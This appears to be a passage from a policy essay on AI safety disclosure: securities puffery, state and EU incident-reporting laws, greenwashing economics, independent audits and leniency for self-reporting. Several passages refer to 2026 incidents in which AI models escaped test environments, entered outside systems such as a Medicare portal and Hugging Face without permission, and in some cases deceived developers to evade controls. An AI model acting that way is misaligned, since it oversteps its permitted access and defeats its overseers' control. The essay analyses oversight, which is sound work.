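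Warnings can also mislead when they present something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it allegedly knew that a political consultancy already had. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning. Anthropic's prospectus is less likely to mislead in this way because it describes actual incidents.

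The other main defence is puffery, praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact. Courts assume a reasonable investor knows that every company says such things. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a claim against the health insurer Cigna over general statements about its integrity and commitment to following the rules. A court would probably treat OpenAI's sentence "We build for safety at every step" the same way.

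A company loses this protection as it adds checkable details. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety came first and published accident rates to support the claim. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that the rates were false, and after a judge let their case proceed, it settled for $265 million.

Uber advertised the "safest ride on the road", which sounds like puffery, but it also made specific claims about its background checks on drivers. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued over those claims, and in 2016 Uber agreed to pay up to $25 million.

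These rules encourage vagueness. A developer that publishes a figure can be sued over it, while one that talks only about its values probably can't. Saying nothing is safer still, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that under the main rule against securities fraud, a company can be liable for an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. If a company would prefer not to publish specific safety information, governments need laws that require it to.

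### What the disclosure laws require

Several states and the European Union now have such laws. Tam, in *United States*, gives the starting dates of the California and New York laws and of the Illinois audits, and Fischer and Presta compare the reporting deadlines.

| Law | Main duties begin | Deadline for a serious incident | Check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit under this law |
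| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office supervises developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself |

California requires the most public disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Incident reports go to the state's emergency office, which will publish only anonymized summaries. New York's law is similar.

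In Europe, the most detailed information goes to the regulator. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They have to publish a summary only where that would help control the risk. An official at the AI Office therefore knows more than a European reporter, and may know much more than a Californian official.

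None of the deadlines would clearly have applied to the breakouts of 2026. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Ordinary reports go to the state government, so even a clear case under California's SB 53 would not have guaranteed that Australia heard about the breach of its Medicare portal.

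The EU definition has similar gaps. It refers to death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can also qualify, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI nevertheless reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

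Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may challenge that reading in court.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, but in December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could start in December or January. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. That timing gives OpenAI a further argument against a fine for the attack itself.

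Penalties for misleading statements vary widely. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts honest mistakes that were reasonable. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales, including for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading answers.

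At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, and 3% of its sales for a year would be about $2 billion. California's penalty is therefore trivial unless the state can prove many violations or the publicity hurts more than the fine. The law is still better than no law, because The Midas Project could argue that OpenAI had broken SB 53, not just a promise, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

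Whistleblower protection matters most where no outsider checks the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules might not have covered Jacob Coxon, who researched model training and spoke to the public. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too mainly protects reports to officials and managers.

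New York relies on its general whistleblower law. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower AI law on internal reporting and whistleblower protection. EU law covers more people, including contractors and former employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger is imminent.

### Why a higher penalty can produce silence

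Punishing safety-washing more severely might make AI developers less open. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell found in *Greenwash: Corporate Environmental Disclosure under Threat of Audit* (2011) that punishing companies for greenwashing could have this effect.

In one economic model of corporate environmental disclosure, a company's activities can turn out well or badly for the environment, and the company may or may not know which. It can publish everything it knows, publish only the good news, or say nothing. An activist group may then audit the company and punish it if it publicised a success while hiding a failure. The group can't safely punish a company that said nothing, because the company may not have known about the failure.

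Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A developer has a good test result and a bad one. Boasting about the good result is worth 10 to the company. There is a 20% chance that someone will expose the bad result, in which case the company pays a penalty. With a penalty of 40, the expected cost is $0.2 \times 40 = 8$, so the boast brings a net gain of 2. With a penalty of 60, the expected cost is 12, so the boast brings a net loss of 2. Boasting is unprofitable whenever the penalty exceeds 50.

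The higher penalty stops the company from boasting but doesn't make it publish the bad result. Suppose admitting the bad result would cost the company 15 in lost business. Publishing both results would then leave it 5 worse off, and it could avoid any loss by saying nothing.

| Rule | Boast and hide the bad result | Publish both | Say nothing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 40 for a misleading boast | 2 | −5 | 0 | Boasts |
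| Penalty of 60 for a misleading boast | −2 | −5 | 0 | Says nothing |
| Penalty of 60, plus 30 for failing to report a bad result | −8 | −5 | −6 | Publishes both |

Under the rule in the bottom row, a company that boasts and hides the bad result risks both penalties, or 90 in all. A company that stays silent now risks a penalty too, so it loses least by telling the whole truth.

Lyon and Maxwell found that companies with middling prospects had the most reason to greenwash. A company that people expect to do well adds little to its reputation with a success, but a failure would hurt it. A company that people expect to do badly gains a lot from a success and loses little by admitting a failure, so it has little reason to withhold either. If the same is true of AI, tougher punishment for misleading claims is most likely to silence developers with good reputations, because they have the most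 to lose from a bad result.

The model fits AI imperfectly. A frontier developer has to say something, because customers want to know what its systems do and investors expect a prospectus, but it can keep quiet about the particular tests and incidents that outsiders most need to know about. Silence is less harmful than false reassurance, since people who hear nothing may stay wary. A government that could pass only one rule might reasonably punish misleading boasts and accept some silence.

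As a remedy, Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which require them to track their effects on the environment. A company with such a system can't easily claim ignorance, so its silence starts to look like concealment. For AI developers, the equivalent is a duty to run specified tests and keep the results. If the law requires a test for whether a model can escape its restrictions, a developer that publishes no result has either broken the law by skipping the test or got an unfavorable result.

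### Compulsory reports and outside checks

Compulsory reporting works only if companies can't define incidents in a way that excludes the embarrassing ones. A better definition would not require death or injury. It could cover any case in which a model gained access to an outside system without permission, whatever the developer thought the model was trying to do. A clerk could apply that rule to the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach without settling a debate about AI risk.

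The law should also specify whom developers must tell first. If a model enters another organisation's systems, the developer should tell that organisation within a day or two so that it can look for damage, even if the developer doesn't yet understand what happened. The regulator can get a fuller account later. Public disclosure can wait until the victim has fixed the weakness, as long as the law sets a final deadline. With staggered deadlines, OpenAI could not have used its unfinished investigation to justify a month of silence.

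A broad rule would produce many trivial reports, and officials might miss a serious one among them. A short standard form would help, with a fuller report only when the regulator asks for one. Developers might also run fewer risky tests if they had to disclose every accident publicly, and they find some dangers through those tests before customers encounter them. This is a good reason to punish concealment more severely than the accident.

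Outside checks raise the chance of exposure. In the example above, if the chance that someone exposes the bad result falls from 20% to 15%, boasting costs the company 3.5, silence 4.5 and honesty still 5, so the company goes back to boasting even though the penalties haven't changed.

California officials seem to want both kinds of rule. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals that would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. They would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom recently signed bills that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. The wider proposals are recommendations that the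 legislature would have to turn into law.

Developers may have auditors sooner under the White House accord. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it.

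*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was exceeding the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

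AI audits are harder to repeat because there is no agreed unit for measuring safety. Few organisations are skilled enough to test frontier models, so a lottery to choose auditors would have a small pool to draw from. But a regulator could collect fees from all developers, pay the auditors itself and have a second team redo a sample of the tests. These changes would address much of the worry about developers choosing lenient evaluators.

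### Lower penalties for prompt self-reporting

The remaining choice is whether to treat companies more leniently when they report themselves. American officials are already moving in this direction, although accounts of their plan differ. CNA reported that the White House task force, which met on 12 November, had discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies that suffer the attacks. Relaying a Bloomberg report, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* says instead that agencies should limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report serious incidents.

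A bank that a model broke into is a victim, and punishing it for weak defences may only discourage it from asking for help. The model's developer, by contrast, created the danger. Two of the three accounts support the narrower reading, but they don't show whether developers would benefit too.

The argument for leniency is that a lower fine for companies that report themselves can make reporting less expensive than hiding. Suppose an incident carries a fine of 40, hiding it adds 30 if it is exposed, and the chance of exposure is again 20%. Hiding costs an expected $0.2 \times 70 = 14$, while reporting costs a certain 40, so the company hides the incident. If the fine for a company that reports itself is only 13, the company reports, because 13 is less than 14.

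Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the general principle in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting* (1994). A company will report itself if it pays slightly less by doing so than it could expect to lose by hiding the incident. It also has almost as much reason as before to prevent the incident, which now costs it 13 instead of an expected 14.

Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, so an official might guess too low and set the reduced fine at 2. Companies would still report, but an incident would cost them 2 instead of 14, so they would spend less on preventing the next one. Outside checks greatly reduce this problem. If auditors raise the chance of exposure to 60%, hiding an incident costs the company 42, so it reports even at the full fine of 40.

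There is also some evidence that leniency mainly attracts reports of minor violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared those disclosures with violations the agency found itself and concluded that the self-reported ones were typically minor. AI developers could likewise use many minor reports as safety branding, appearing candid while withholding their worst incident.

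Supporters of leniency can point to cartels, where the first company to confess to fixing prices can escape punishment and each member fears that another will confess first. A developer hiding an incident has no fellow conspirator to fear, but it may worry that an employee, the victim or an independent researcher will reveal it. Protecting whistleblowers therefore also makes leniency more effective.

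The environmental agency's conditions are a reasonable starting point for AI. A company must generally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, before the government or someone else would have found it, and must usually fix it within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm don't qualify, and the agency can still take away any profit the company made by breaking the rules. An AI rule should also leave victims free to sue for their losses.

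Under conditions like these, OpenAI would have got no discount for the Medicare breach, because it waited about a month. Google would have got none for the Gemini hacks if it told nobody until a reporter called. Anthropic might have got one for the visa applications, but only if it could show from its records that it had discovered them no more than 21 days before it told the State Department on 8 October.
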